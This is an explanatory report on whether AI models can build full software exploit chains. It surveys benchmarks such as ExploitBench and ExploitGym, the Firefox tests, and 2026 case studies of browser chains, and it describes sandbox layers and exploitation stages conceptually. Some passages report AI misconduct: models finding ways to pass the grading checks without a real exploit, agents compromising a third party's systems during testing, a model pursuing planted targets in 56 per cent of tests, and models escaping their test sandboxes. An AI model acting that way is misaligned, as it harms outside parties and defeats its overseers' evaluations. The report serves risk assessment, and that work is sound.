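# Can AI build full exploit chains without human experts? Forecasts, disagreements and evidence

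## What is a full exploit chain, and what would it mean for AI to build one alone?

An exploit chain is a series of attacks on software in which each step gives the attacker the access needed for the next. Each attack relies on a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what a system should forbid. An exploit is a program or an input that uses a vulnerability to do something forbidden, such as running the attacker's own code on someone else's computer. The makers of browsers, phones and operating systems put several barriers between an outsider and the machine, and a single exploit usually gets past only one of them. A full chain gets past every barrier between the attacker's starting point and the control they want.

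Few people can build a full exploit chain. In *Zero to Calc in Six Days*, Dolan-Gavitt (2026) estimated that before large language models, a full chain against Google's Chrome browser took a team of four six to nine months. Skill seems to have been scarcer than money. GitHub's *One day short of a full chain* (2021) describes how one researcher in the company's security lab got from a web page to the core of an Android phone's operating system, with no special resources except time to focus on the problem.

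In 2026, AI companies and security firms published exploit chains built largely by language models, and specialists now disagree about how much skill an attacker still needs. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but much of it arises because people in the field use the words "chain" and "alone" in several senses.

### Why one flaw seldom suffices

Almost every web page carries code that the browser has to run without knowing whether its author means harm. Browser makers assume that attackers will sometimes take over the part of the browser that handles pages, so they confine that part in a sandbox, a barrier that keeps a hijacked program from reaching the rest of the machine. Even if an attacker finds a serious flaw in the page-handling code and takes control of it, they can't freely open the user's files or install anything.

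Makers also add mitigations, defences that make flaws harder to exploit without removing them, so even a serious flaw can be a long way from a working exploit. A common mitigation is address space layout randomisation, in which the operating system places a program's parts at unpredictable positions in memory. An attacker who can overwrite memory then does not know which positions to target, and may need a second flaw just to learn the layout. The researcher behind Zero Day Engineering, who reported security flaws in several parts of Chrome, had to deal with three Chrome-specific mitigations while writing exploits for them, on top of older defences such as randomisation.

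Phones work the same way. Android runs each app in its own sandbox. Beneath the apps is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and every other program. The GitHub researcher needed three flaws to get from a web page to the kernel. The first, in Chrome's audio code, gave control of the process that handles the page. The second, in Chrome's payment code, allowed an escape from the browser's sandbox. The third, in a Qualcomm graphics driver, gave control of the kernel. On desktop computers and servers, the last step is often to go from an ordinary user's rights to an administrator's, which is called privilege escalation.

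Some targets have fewer layers of protection. A network feature that runs inside the kernel has no sandbox around it, so a single flaw there can be very useful to an attacker. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) lists one such attack on Linux, which ran commands over the network with full administrator's rights, without a login, on any server using a particular networking feature.

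### A browser chain from page to machine

Chrome makes a good example because its layers are well documented. Suppose a user opens a malicious page.

The page's JavaScript runs in an engine called V8. A flaw in V8 lets the attacker read and alter memory that the page should have no access to, but an inner sandbox limits how far that access reaches. Dolan-Gavitt explains that V8 keeps most of its objects in a reserved four-gigabyte region and records the position of many of them as an offset within that region, so a corrupted offset still points somewhere inside it. The attacker can do nearly anything to the page's own data but still cannot run native code, meaning instructions that the processor executes directly.

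Leaving the inner sandbox usually takes another flaw. This sandbox is fairly new. *Let the Cache Cache and Let the WebAssembly Assemble* (2024), a talk at the Black Hat security conference, describes how the sandbox's official beta release in Chrome 123 blocked every publicly disclosed escape technique, along with their likely variants. The speakers had found another way out, which they used against Chrome and Microsoft's Edge at the Pwn2Own hacking contest that year. An attacker who escapes the sandbox controls the renderer, the process that turns a page's code into what the user sees.

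The operating system enforces the outer sandbox around the renderer. The renderer has to send requests to more privileged parts of the browser, and attackers look for the next flaw in those parts. If they find one, their code runs outside the sandbox, typically with the user's permissions. To control the whole machine, they may then need privilege escalation through a flaw in the operating system.

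A chain doesn't need exactly one flaw per barrier. A Chrome chain that the AI company Anthropic published in October 2026 used four flaws to get outside the outer sandbox. According to The Hacker News, it used one of the four to read memory and learn the layout of the more privileged process. Attackers can also sometimes use one flaw to get past two barriers. *4 Spy Groups Used BlueMoon on Chrome, Windows in One Week* (Jungco, 2026) reports on an attack kit that combined two V8 flaws with one Windows flaw. The kit used the Windows flaw both to leave the browser's sandbox and to gain higher rights.

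Writers also differ in how much of an attack they mean by "chain". *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) uses "full exploit chains" for Windows attacks that start with the attacker already running programs on the machine as an ordinary user. Each attack was built from one assigned vulnerability, and the model chained together the separate abilities it gained from that vulnerability. *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit*, by the security firm Hacktron, uses "exploit chain" for an attack that it also calls a renderer exploit, which is about halfway through the sequence above. One of the five "attack chains" in Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) crashes a Windows server and keeps it down. These uses are all reasonable, but a count of "full chains" means little unless we know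 where each one started and stopped.

### Four kinds of work

Building a chain involves four jobs that require different skills, and a model or a person can be good at one and poor at another.

The first is finding flaws. An attacker may look for a zero-day, a vulnerability the vendor doesn't know about and hasn't fixed. Or they may use an N-day, which is publicly known or already patched but still present on machines that nobody has updated. N-days save most of the searching because the vendor's patch shows which code changed, and so where the flaw was. Attackers usually prove that they have found a flaw, and understand what triggers it, by producing an input that crashes the program.

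A crash is of little use to an attacker who wants control. The second job is to turn it into a primitive, a limited and reusable ability, such as reading a chosen piece of memory that should be out of reach. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, built a test around this distinction because most earlier tests of language models counted a crash as success. They divide the exploitation of a V8 flaw into 16 capabilities on five tiers:

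1. reaching the faulty code;
2. triggering the flaw;
3. gaining primitives that work inside the inner sandbox;
4. gaining primitives that work on the memory of the whole process;
5. taking control of what the process executes.

(The benchmark numbers its tiers the other way, with control as tier 1.) A program grades the model's work, using a method that depends on the tier. It records which lines of code ran to check whether the model reached the flaw, and it compares the vulnerable version of V8 with the fixed one to check whether the model triggered it. Primitives have to pass a challenge. To test a claimed reading primitive, for instance, the program hides a random number in memory and checks whether the exploit can fetch it. Even the highest tier doesn't include escaping Chrome's outer sandbox. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) compares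 reaching that tier to taking over a single browser tab.

Joining the primitives is a separate task. Each one works only under certain conditions and must leave the program in a state from which the next can start. In an experiment by Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 worked from Windows patches and in several trials gained the ability to read and write memory anywhere, along with a leak of the kernel's randomised layout. A specialist would regard those as most of what the exploit needs. The model never combined them into administrator-level control, while a stronger one, Claude Mythos Preview, did so for eight vulnerabilities.

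The last step is making the whole chain work reliably on real targets. A proof of concept only has to work once, on a machine its author has set up. The GitHub account describes "a world of difference" between that and a tool for compromising people in the real world, whose computers differ in software version, hardware and what else is running. A failed exploit tends to crash the program it attacks, which may alert the victim, and Cheng and colleagues note that an attacker may get only one attempt. Because every stage has to work in the same run, a chain is normally less reliable than its least reliable stage.

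*Journey to Root, Episode I*, from the security firm Calif, gives some idea of how the effort divides between finding flaws and turning them into a working chain. A team using several AI models found its first Chrome flaw in March 2026, began work on a five-flaw chain in April and had a reliable exploit in the first week of June. The team worked part-time and also needed four other flaws, so the dates do not show how long the joining and stabilising took. Even with AI help, though, getting from the first flaw to a reliable exploit took months.

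### Degrees of human involvement

"Autonomous" sounds like a yes-or-no property. In practice people contribute more or less, and at different points. Four positions cover most of the range.

| Position | What people do | What the model does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert-led | Choose the flaws, design the exploit, write the hard parts | Reads code, explains crashes, drafts pieces on request |
| Directed | Pick targets, supply context, reject bad results, decide which pieces to join | Searches, tests ideas, writes most of the exploit |
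| Nudged | Set the task and step in now and then when the model stalls | Plans the work and carries it through |
| One prompt | Prepare the workspace and write the opening instruction | Everything afterwards |

Real cases do not always fit a single row. In Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit*, the model used a published patch to build a working memory primitive for a flaw that had no public exploit, after what the researcher calls a day of struggle. The researcher then picked an already disclosed escape from V8's inner sandbox and told the model to combine the two. The model wrote difficult code, but an expert chose the approach, so the case falls somewhere between expert-led and directed. Three months later, Hacktron reported that a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, had produced a renderer exploit from start to finish with "limited nudges".

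To classify a case, readers need to know who chose the target, who supplied the flaws, who redirected the work when it hit a dead end, who decided which pieces to combine, which defences were on, and whether the target was current. Published accounts often leave out two or three of these details.

Whoever chooses the target can contribute a lot of expertise. Someone who knows browsers will point a model at a component that has had serious flaws before and is heavily exposed to untrusted pages, which may save the model weeks of work. Supplying the flaw matters even more, because it can remove one of the four jobs altogether. In ExploitBench, no person helps the model during a run, so it belongs in the bottom row of the table. But the opening prompt identifies the vulnerability, describes it and includes the patch that fixed it, so the benchmark tests unaided exploitation and not discovery,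 as Lee and Brumley intended.

Some corrections only encourage the model, such as "keep going", while others supply expertise, such as "that address is randomised, so find a leak first". Encouragement needs no expert, and in one variant of ExploitBench software provides it automatically, urging a model to use its remaining turns if it stops early and warning it when the limit is near. A person who sees why an approach can never work and redirects the search is doing what a senior exploit developer does for a junior one. So is a person who decides which pieces to join, because that requires judging which of several half-working primitives will get past the next barrier.

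How hard an exploit is to build depends on which defences are on and how old the target software is. ExploitBench runs V8 with its ordinary protections on, while the standard setting of ExploitGym, another benchmark that Cheng and colleagues used, turns off protections such as V8's inner sandbox. Xiao and colleagues tested Firefox exploits against the browser's JavaScript engine alone, which made results easy to check but didn't test the browser's outer barriers. The Hacktron researcher's first target was Chrome 138, an old release. The exploit also worked on a copy of Chrome in everyday use that hadn't been updated. Exploits for old software can therefore still do harm, but they are weaker evidence of what a model can do to a fully patched machine.

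People also do work before the first prompt. For the Windows tests, Xiao and colleagues gave the model a reconstruction of the program's source code, a list of the functions the patch had changed, and a test machine set to crash as soon as the model triggered a memory flaw. This is all standard equipment that an attacker could assemble, but someone has to know what to include.

### Two observers, one set of facts

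People can agree on what happened and still disagree about whether an AI built an exploit chain alone, as an invented case shows. An engineer at a software company, who has never written an exploit, gives a model the current version of a popular browser with all its defences on. The engineer tells it in one sentence to get from a web page to running code outside the sandbox. The model finds its own flaws, and by the second day it has control inside the page engine. It then tries the same escape from the inner sandbox eleven times without success. The engineer reads the log and types, "This isn't working. Try a different component." The model switches components and escapes the inner sandbox. On the fourth day it presents two candidate routes through the outer sandbox for the engineer to choose between, and the engineer picks the one that has crashed less often. That evening the exploit opens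 the calculator program, the traditional harmless proof that an attacker's code has run.

One observer calls this autonomous because nobody with exploit skills took part, and any patient person could have typed the two messages. Another says it was not, because a human twice made a decision that may have determined the outcome. Without the first message, the model might have used its whole budget on further attempts. The observers agree on what happened, but one is asking whether the work needed an expert and the other whether it needed a person at all. The need for an expert matters more to someone worried about criminals without training. The need for any person matters more to someone worried about a model that attacks systems with nobody watching, or about one operator running a thousand attacks at the same time.

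Running the same task twenty times with the engineer's two messages and twenty times without them could settle part of this disagreement. If the success rates match, the messages made no difference. If nearly all the unaided runs fail, the engineer supplied something the model lacked, however ordinary it looked. Published accounts of full chains tend to describe a single successful project, so arguments about autonomy often depend on how much weight a reader gives to a few human decisions.

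Something close to the invented case happened in October 2026, when the security firm XBOW published a Chrome chain. The Russian-language *ИИ XBOW самостоятельно собрал цепочку взлома Chrome и Windows* (Antipov, 2026) said in its headline that the firm's AI had put the chain together on its own, while *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (The Hacker News, 2026) credited researchers directing AI agents. At XBOW, people chose the targets and decided which components to join, which fits the second row of the table. Anthropic's five chains from the same month are harder to place. Anthropic wrote that the work took "initial prompting" and "little human involvement", which suggests one of the two lowest rows, but The Hacker News pointed out that the company did not break down what a person did at each step.

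### Three claims that get confused

People who say that AI can now build full chains may mean any of three things.

The weakest claim is that AI has built a full exploit chain at least once. One well-documented case establishes this, however many other attempts fail. This was largely settled some time ago for chains in which people played a limited or undisclosed part. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had chained several browser flaws into exploits that escaped both the renderer and operating system sandboxes. People can still dispute which row of the table a given case belongs in.

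A stronger claim is that AI can do it routinely. Judging that claim requires knowing how many targets the model tried, how many attempts it made at each, and how much the failures cost. A showcase of five successes provides none of this information. Dependability can also refer to either how often a model produces a result when asked or how often a finished exploit works when somebody runs it on a new machine. Xiao and colleagues measured the first for an early stage of the chain by giving Mythos Preview 50 trials at each of 18 Firefox patches. For seven of the patches, it produced a crash in all 50 trials. They did not measure the second in those trials. Either rate could be high while the other is low. For example, a model could build a chain on nearly every request, but each chain could fail half the time.

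The third claim is that attackers no longer need specialists. Cheng and colleagues expect exploit development to require "dramatically less specialist expertise" as models of Mythos Preview's level spread. Xiao and colleagues go further, writing that a lone operator with no specialised expertise can turn a month of patches into working exploits for a few thousand dollars. But they also note that a real campaign still requires finding vulnerable targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection. And they tested Anthropic's public models with the safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer cannot do. The evidence therefore bears directly on exploit development, where expertise was scarcest, and less directly on whether an untrained person could complete an attack.

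The third of the three is not simply a further step beyond the other two. A laboratory could have an unreleased model that builds chains every day, and attackers without access to it would need specialists as much as before. Attackers may also manage without specialists of their own even if AI builds chains only rarely, because an exploit is software, and they can share working copies until the vendor's fix reaches their victims. This already happens without any help from AI. Four espionage groups were found with the BlueMoon kit that Jungco described within a single week, and presumably most of them had not built it.

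## What do controlled tests show about models' ability to write exploits?

Researchers measure how often a model succeeds at writing exploits by giving it the same task many times under fixed conditions and recording both successes and failures. In Anthropic's March 2026 test, the best model wrote two browser exploits in several hundred attempts. By September, models from Anthropic and OpenAI had reached or nearly reached the top score on two of the main tests, and OpenAI had built a harder version of one.

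### The Firefox tests

In two weeks of searching Firefox for flaws, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high-severity. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) asked the same model to turn its findings into exploits. They ran the test several hundred times from different starting points, spending about $4,000, and the model produced a working exploit in two cases. Finding the flaws cost roughly a tenth as much as exploiting them.

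In *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the model attacked a cut-down copy of Firefox's JavaScript engine with no sandbox around it, rather than the whole browser. To pass, an exploit had to read a secret file and copy its contents to another file, which JavaScript in that engine has no permission to do. A program checked the result, and the team had to tighten its checks several times because the model kept finding ways to pass without a real exploit.

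The model succeeded only twice in about 350 attempts, even with hints from the team about which code to look at. The team also suspects that the flaw they analysed was an easy one, since exploiting it required no careful arrangement of memory and no second exploit. Still, five other Claude models had failed the same test every time.

A month later, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported the same experiment with Mythos Preview. The model wrote 181 working exploits. In 29 more runs it gained control of a processor register, a partial success that often comes shortly before full control.

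Mythos Preview did not necessarily exploit 181 different flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, which is its published report on the model's abilities and risks, describes the test in detail. The model gets five attempts starting from each of 50 groups of crashes, or 250 in all. It has to survey the crashes and pick one worth developing, so a model that recognises a good flaw may be able to use it repeatedly. The Firefox test is therefore better evidence that a model can build an exploit from a promising crash than that it can exploit any flaw it is given.

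### How ExploitBench works

Many early tests comparing Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were too easy to show much of the large gap between them in exploit writing. Both models scored near the maximum, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* points out. Two harder tests appeared in May 2026.

ExploitBench, the one with 16 abilities on five tiers, uses 41 patched V8 flaws. All of them date from 2024 or later. For each, Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit against the version of V8 in use, so the tasks resemble paid professional work. A run goes like this:

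1. The model receives the vulnerable source code, working copies of V8, debugging tools, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it.
2. It has 300 turns. A turn is one round of reasoning and one action, such as running a command. Lee and Brumley limit turns instead of hours or dollars so that a slow or expensive model suffers no penalty.
3. The model can submit an attempt whenever it likes. The grading program runs the attempt on its own untouched copies of V8, so nothing the model does to its working copy affects the score.
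4. The program repeats the attempt three times, with new secrets and a new memory layout each time, and credits an ability only if the exploit demonstrates it in all three.
5. The model keeps any ability it has earned, so it can develop the pieces separately. The run ends early if it reaches full code execution.

Repeating the test with new memory layouts rules out a common shortcut, which is to rely on fixed addresses. A model may find where something sits in memory, write that address into its exploit and appear to succeed, but the address is wrong on the next repeat. Lee and Brumley counted 429 submissions with fixed addresses, and none earned credit. The repeats also prevent a model from succeeding by reciting a published exploit that contains such addresses, although it may still remember the general technique, as a human specialist would.

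To demonstrate the highest ability, the exploit must make V8 send the operating system a particular request containing a random word. Ordinary JavaScript cannot send that request, so a request with the correct word is good evidence that the attacker's own instructions ran.

Lee and Brumley tested nine models. The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each stage at least once in three runs without encouragement.

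| Model | Triggered the flaw | Built primitives inside the inner sandbox | Built primitives outside it | Ran its own code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
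| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cheng and colleagues give a higher figure for Mythos Preview, 21 of 41 flaws, because they also count the runs in which software prompted the model to keep going. The model succeeded on 16 flaws in those runs alone, so the prompts did not clearly help.

For each of the 18 flaws the model could exploit, it typically succeeded in two of three runs. Its runs cost about $204 each on average, compared with $51 for GPT-5.5, so all 123 runs without encouragement cost about $25,000, or about $1,400 per flaw exploited.

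### Why the inner sandbox was the dividing line

Nearly every model reached the faulty code on nearly every flaw, which is unsurprising because the patch points to it. Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2.6, MiniMax M2.7 and GLM 5.1 triggered some of the flaws but seldom or never got a usable primitive. Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 built primitives, but almost all of their runs stopped at V8's inner sandbox.

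For some flaws in V8's handling of WebAssembly, a compact code format for web pages, the route from the flaw to a primitive inside the sandbox is short and well documented, and a model given the patch can follow it. But to get out of the sandbox, the model has to find a way for data inside the sandbox to affect memory outside it, and the patch may contain no information about how to do that.

More turns would probably not have been enough. Lee and Brumley found that failed runs stopped with widely varying numbers of turns left, whereas most would have ended close to the 300-turn limit if the models had run out of time. Mythos Preview usually finished its successful exploits between turns 110 and 200. It also exploited flaws in V8's compilers, which are harder to reason about because the fault appears only after several stages of automatic optimisation. None of the public models built primitives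 from these compiler flaws.

GPT-5.5 came closest of the other models. On one WebAssembly flaw it gained every ability except running its own code, and it gained that too when Lee and Brumley ran it in Codex, OpenAI's own coding software. Codex also cut the average cost of a run from $51 to $10. Better software around a model can evidently help it complete a missing last step, but here it did so for one flaw, while Mythos Preview exploited 18 without such help.

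### ExploitGym and its two ways of counting

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is broader but less detailed. It covers 898 flaws: 520 in ordinary programs such as the video software FFmpeg, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but normally not the patch. It gets one two-hour attempt at each flaw.

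To prove that an exploit works, the model has to fetch a flag, a secret piece of text that only code with forbidden privileges can read. Another AI agent then reads the record of the run and judges whether the exploit used the assigned flaw. Wang and colleagues count the attempt as a success only if it did.

By that standard, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws, GPT-5.5 on 120, the older GPT-5.4 on 54 and Opus 4.6 on 15. No other model succeeded on more than 15. These results come from the standard setting, in which the main defences are off. When Wang and colleagues switched the defences on, most of the exploits stopped working.

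Counting flags instead gives higher totals: 226 for Mythos Preview, 210 for GPT-5.5 and 36 for Opus 4.6. In the extra cases, the models ran forbidden code through a different flaw from the one assigned. Usually a model found a more useful flaw near the assigned one and switched to it. More rarely, it abandoned the assigned flaw as a dead end and began auditing the program for others. Wang and colleagues exclude these cases to compare models on the same flaws. The flag count is arguably the better measure of danger, since an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked.

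The judging is fairly dependable. Two of the researchers labelled 58 runs by hand. A judge built on GPT-5.5 matched their labels on all 58, and one built on Claude matched on 56. Both of the Claude judge's errors gave a run too much credit, and only that judge scored the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 runs, so those two scores could be slightly high.

In other respects the scores are probably too low. Some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit, and nobody knows how many. The two-hour time limit also matters. When given six hours, Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing after the first thirty minutes, but Mythos Preview was still adding successes at the end. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview took slightly more than two hours on average just to build its first primitive outside the inner sandbox, which suggests that two hours is a tight limit.

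This may help to explain why Mythos Preview exploited 44 per cent of the V8 flaws in ExploitBench with the defences on, but only 21 per cent of those in ExploitGym with them off. ExploitGym also allowed one attempt instead of three, withheld the patch and included many flaws found by automated testing, which tend to be less serious. Success rates from the two tests therefore cannot be compared directly, even for the same model and target program.

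Mythos Preview's success rate was also 21 per cent on ordinary programs, but only 6 per cent in the kernel. GPT-5.5 did better in the kernel, with 22 successes to Mythos Preview's 12. Kernel flaws often depend on timing that the attacker can't fully control, and a crash leaves little information about what went wrong.

### What a supplied flaw leaves out

All of these tests start after somebody has found the flaw. That is fairly realistic for N-days, which Xiao and colleagues studied directly in Firefox and Windows, but for zero-days it leaves out the work of finding the flaw. ExploitBench provides a little more than the flaw's location, because many V8 patches include a small test that triggers the flaw.

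A model given a single flaw also doesn't have to choose flaws that work together in a chain. ExploitBench's grading program runs each exploit on one known version of V8, so a top score is weak evidence that the exploit would work reliably elsewhere.

An internal Anthropic test also requires the model to find the flaw itself. The model gets a fully patched open-source program and a place to start, with no hint of where a flaw might be. The programs come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously feeds software random inputs to find crashes. In the April version, Carlini and colleagues made one run from each of about 7,000 starting points. Opus 4.6 reached the third of five severity levels once and never went higher. On ten targets, Mythos Preview gained complete control of what the program executed.

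Anthropic's September card reports a smaller version with about 830 starting points. Mythos 5.1 found at least a crash in 78.7 per cent of trials, but took full control of 17 targets, about 2 per cent. Two other recent Claude models, Mythos 5 and Opus 5, found crashes about equally often and took control of 13 and 4. The three models therefore differed little in how often they found a flaw, and more in how often they could use it to take control. The same models score much higher when someone gives them a promising flaw, but those scores don't show how often they would take full control if they had to find the flaw themselves.

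### Scores since the summer of 2026

The Firefox test is now almost useless for comparing the best models. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, wrote working exploits in 221 of 250 attempts, Mythos 5.1 in 245, and Opus 5 in 131. Some of the improvement may come from training on published accounts of exploits, since Mythos 5.1's training data runs to June 2026, three months after Anthropic described in detail how Opus 4.6 had exploited one of the Firefox flaws.

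On ExploitBench, Mythos 5.1 reached full code execution in 222 of 410 runs. This result is not directly comparable with Mythos Preview's 21 of 41, which counts flaws rather than runs. But Mythos 5.1 had ten runs per flaw, so it must have exploited at least 23 flaws. It averaged about 12 of the 16 abilities per run.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench. OpenAI was wary of the result because the model might have learned about the flaws in training. Lee and Brumley had published the test's code online in May, along with records of the public models' attempts. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra scored 39.0 per cent on it, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

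Astra's memory of the original 41 flaws may not explain the whole drop. The 20 new flaws may be harder, and Google may have strengthened V8 in the meantime. But 39 per cent is the better estimate of what Astra can do with a V8 flaw it has not seen before. During the new test, the model also found two zero-days and used them in an exploit chain, although the task had supplied a flaw.

Astra scored 42.4 per cent on ExploitGym, Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports, so there is still room for improvement. VPN Central's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Find and Patch Vulnerabilities Faster* lists GPT-5.5 at 25.95 per cent on the same test and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version adapted for security work, at 39.5 per cent. If OpenAI tested all three models the same way, Astra is only slightly ahead of GPT-5.5-Cyber. Wang and colleagues' result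 for GPT-5.5 in May was much lower, at 120 successes out of 898 (13 per cent), so their settings must have differed. The threefold rise from that result to Astra's may therefore partly reflect the change in settings. Anthropic uses a set of 869 of these tasks and has each model judge its own exploits, so its counts aren't exactly comparable with the May results either.

Tests of exploit writing now have to withstand attacks by the models being tested, because models have also found ways to cheat that go well beyond using a fixed address. In what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, agents running ExploitGym compromised a third party's systems. OpenAI later took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56 per cent of tests. Astra never did, and still solved some of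 the tasks properly.

Ordinary customers cannot get these results, because Anthropic and OpenAI both measured their models with safeguards removed or relaxed. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's standard filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any exploit, and in 88 per cent of cases the filters stopped it before it took any action. The scores measure what the models can do for their developers, approved security researchers and anyone who gets past the filters.

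The two companies drew different conclusions from their September results. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical", its highest level of cybersecurity risk, meaning that with the right tools the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI based this rating partly on expert-led work in which Astra built complete exploit chains against a browser and an operating system. It had said that GPT-5.6, one generation earlier, could find flaws and pieces of exploits but could not carry out a whole attack on a hardened target unaided. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two risk tiers, for models that still depend on people in large operations, but said the model was getting closer to the upper tier.

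Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that it is better at finding vulnerabilities. The "sandbox escapes" in the title are cases where the model breaks out of the environment its testers put it in, so a drop in them does not mean that the model has become worse at writing exploits that escape a browser's sandbox.

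Astra did less well in an outside test than a perfect score on ExploitBench would suggest. The security firm Irregular gives models concrete goals on real software and hardware, without planting flaws or preparing a route. Some tasks require a new vulnerability, and others require a known one in a realistic set-up. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 per cent of the easy tasks, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14 and 17 per cent at each level. Neither model solved any tasks in the top category, "Elite".

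## Which full chains have been built with AI, and what did people still do?

Between April and November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and three security firms described attacks, built largely by language models, on widely used software. Their accounts cover work that benchmarks usually leave out, such as moving from one exploit to the next in a real product, and several also describe what people did.

The earliest full browser chain among them is from April, by Mythos Preview, and Anthropic says it joined four flaws. Without human help, the model also broke into FreeBSD, an operating system used mainly on servers. It did this over a network, without a login, and gained full administrator rights. Mythos Preview was not publicly available, so most outsiders who wanted to know what an ordinary attacker could do had to test weaker models.

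### Spring: experts steering public models

Mohan Pedhapati, chief technical officer of Hacktron, tried to build a full exploit chain against Discord, a chat program, with Claude Opus 4.6. Like many desktop apps, Discord contains its own copy of Chrome's engine, and such copies tend to lag behind Google's releases by weeks or months. Discord's was Chrome 138, nine major versions out of date, which left it open to flaws that Google had already fixed. Discord also ran its main window without the outer sandbox, so an attacker needed only two flaws, one to corrupt memory in V8 and one to escape V8's inner sandbox.

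Pedhapati collected the flaws that Google had fixed since Chrome 138 and asked the model to choose promising ones by reading the patches. Most of the money went on this stage. Over 22 sessions, the model tried 27 approaches that failed. It could not exploit one flaw that Pedhapati knew how to exploit, and neither of them could exploit another that real attackers had already used. Eventually he stopped letting the model choose and assigned it a flaw that looked workable from its own exploration, but that it had not identified as the easier option.

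The project took about a week, $2,283 in model charges and about 20 hours of Pedhapati's time, which he valued at $4,000. He noticed when the model was repeating itself, ended unproductive sessions and steered it towards better targets. He says he never used the debugger, explained V8 to the model or taught it how to exploit anything.

Picking a workable flaw out of a long list of patches takes expert judgement as well as patience, even if the instruction is one line long. Pedhapati had relevant expertise, having presented research on attacking this kind of app at the Black Hat and DEF CON conferences in 2022.

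The exploit was also not yet a usable attack on Discord's users. According to its write-up, the target was a test build of Chrome 138, and an attacker would have needed another flaw in Discord's website to deliver the malicious code. Other apps on Pedhapati's computer, including Slack and Anthropic's Claude Desktop, also contained old versions of Chrome, but with the outer sandbox on. He thought a third exploit to escape that sandbox was feasible in theory, but said he had run out of patience with Opus. He was about 60 per cent confident that someone could break into Claude Desktop with a few thousand dollars and enough supervision.

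Calif was looking for new flaws while Hacktron was reusing old ones. Its team of three worked part-time with Gemini, Claude and Codex. In March they found their first flaw, in Chrome's GPU process, which handles graphics. They found the V8 flaws about a month later and finished the exploits for the renderer within two weeks. By early May they could demonstrate the chain on Windows, but it failed too often, so they tuned it on and off for a couple more weeks until it worked almost every time. Google paid them $117,000 in rewards. Calif estimates that a leading offensive security firm, working more or less full-time, would once have needed six months to a year to build such a chain.

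Three of the five flaws gave control of the renderer, and the other two gave control of the GPU process. Chrome trusts the GPU process more than the renderer but still restricts it, so the attacker would need at least one more step to reach the user's files. Calif calls this a full chain, but it doesn't meet the stricter definition, which requires passing every barrier on the way to the machine.

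People on the team chose what information to show a model, asked it for a shortlist of exploitable bugs, and discussed each candidate with the model before accepting or rejecting it. They did not leave agents to find the flaws on their own. Calif considers the choice of information decisive in finding them.

The models did more of the work once the flaws were known. Claude and Codex took over the fragile, tedious job of arranging memory so that the exploit would work reliably. The researchers set the reliability target and tested the result. When the team got stuck because it could read memory only in a distorted form, Claude suggested a mathematical lemma that the researchers didn't know, and this let them recover the exact data.

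Claude did less well alone. When the team left it to adapt the exploit from a V8 test program to the real browser, it tried many strategies without success. A researcher then typed a four-word hint, and Claude solved the problem immediately. The hint was short, but only someone who understood the obstacle could have written it. Calif's people also supplied most of the ideas and checked the results, so this case, like Hacktron's, falls between expert-led and directed.

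Calif writes that the models needed "experienced hands", but Quang Luong, who found all the flaws, had almost no background in browser research. These can both be true if what mattered was general security experience. In that case, AI had already increased the number of people able to attack Chrome by the spring of 2026, though all of them were still professionals.

### Summer: from public patches to unknown flaws

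In July, Pedhapati ran a similar experiment with newer models. Hacktron gave GPT-5.6 Sol (at its Medium and Ultra settings) and Grok 4.5 the source code of a recent version of V8, the one in his own copy of Chrome 149. The models had to look through Google's published security fixes and build an exploit in three stages: primitives inside the inner sandbox, primitives outside it, and running their own code.

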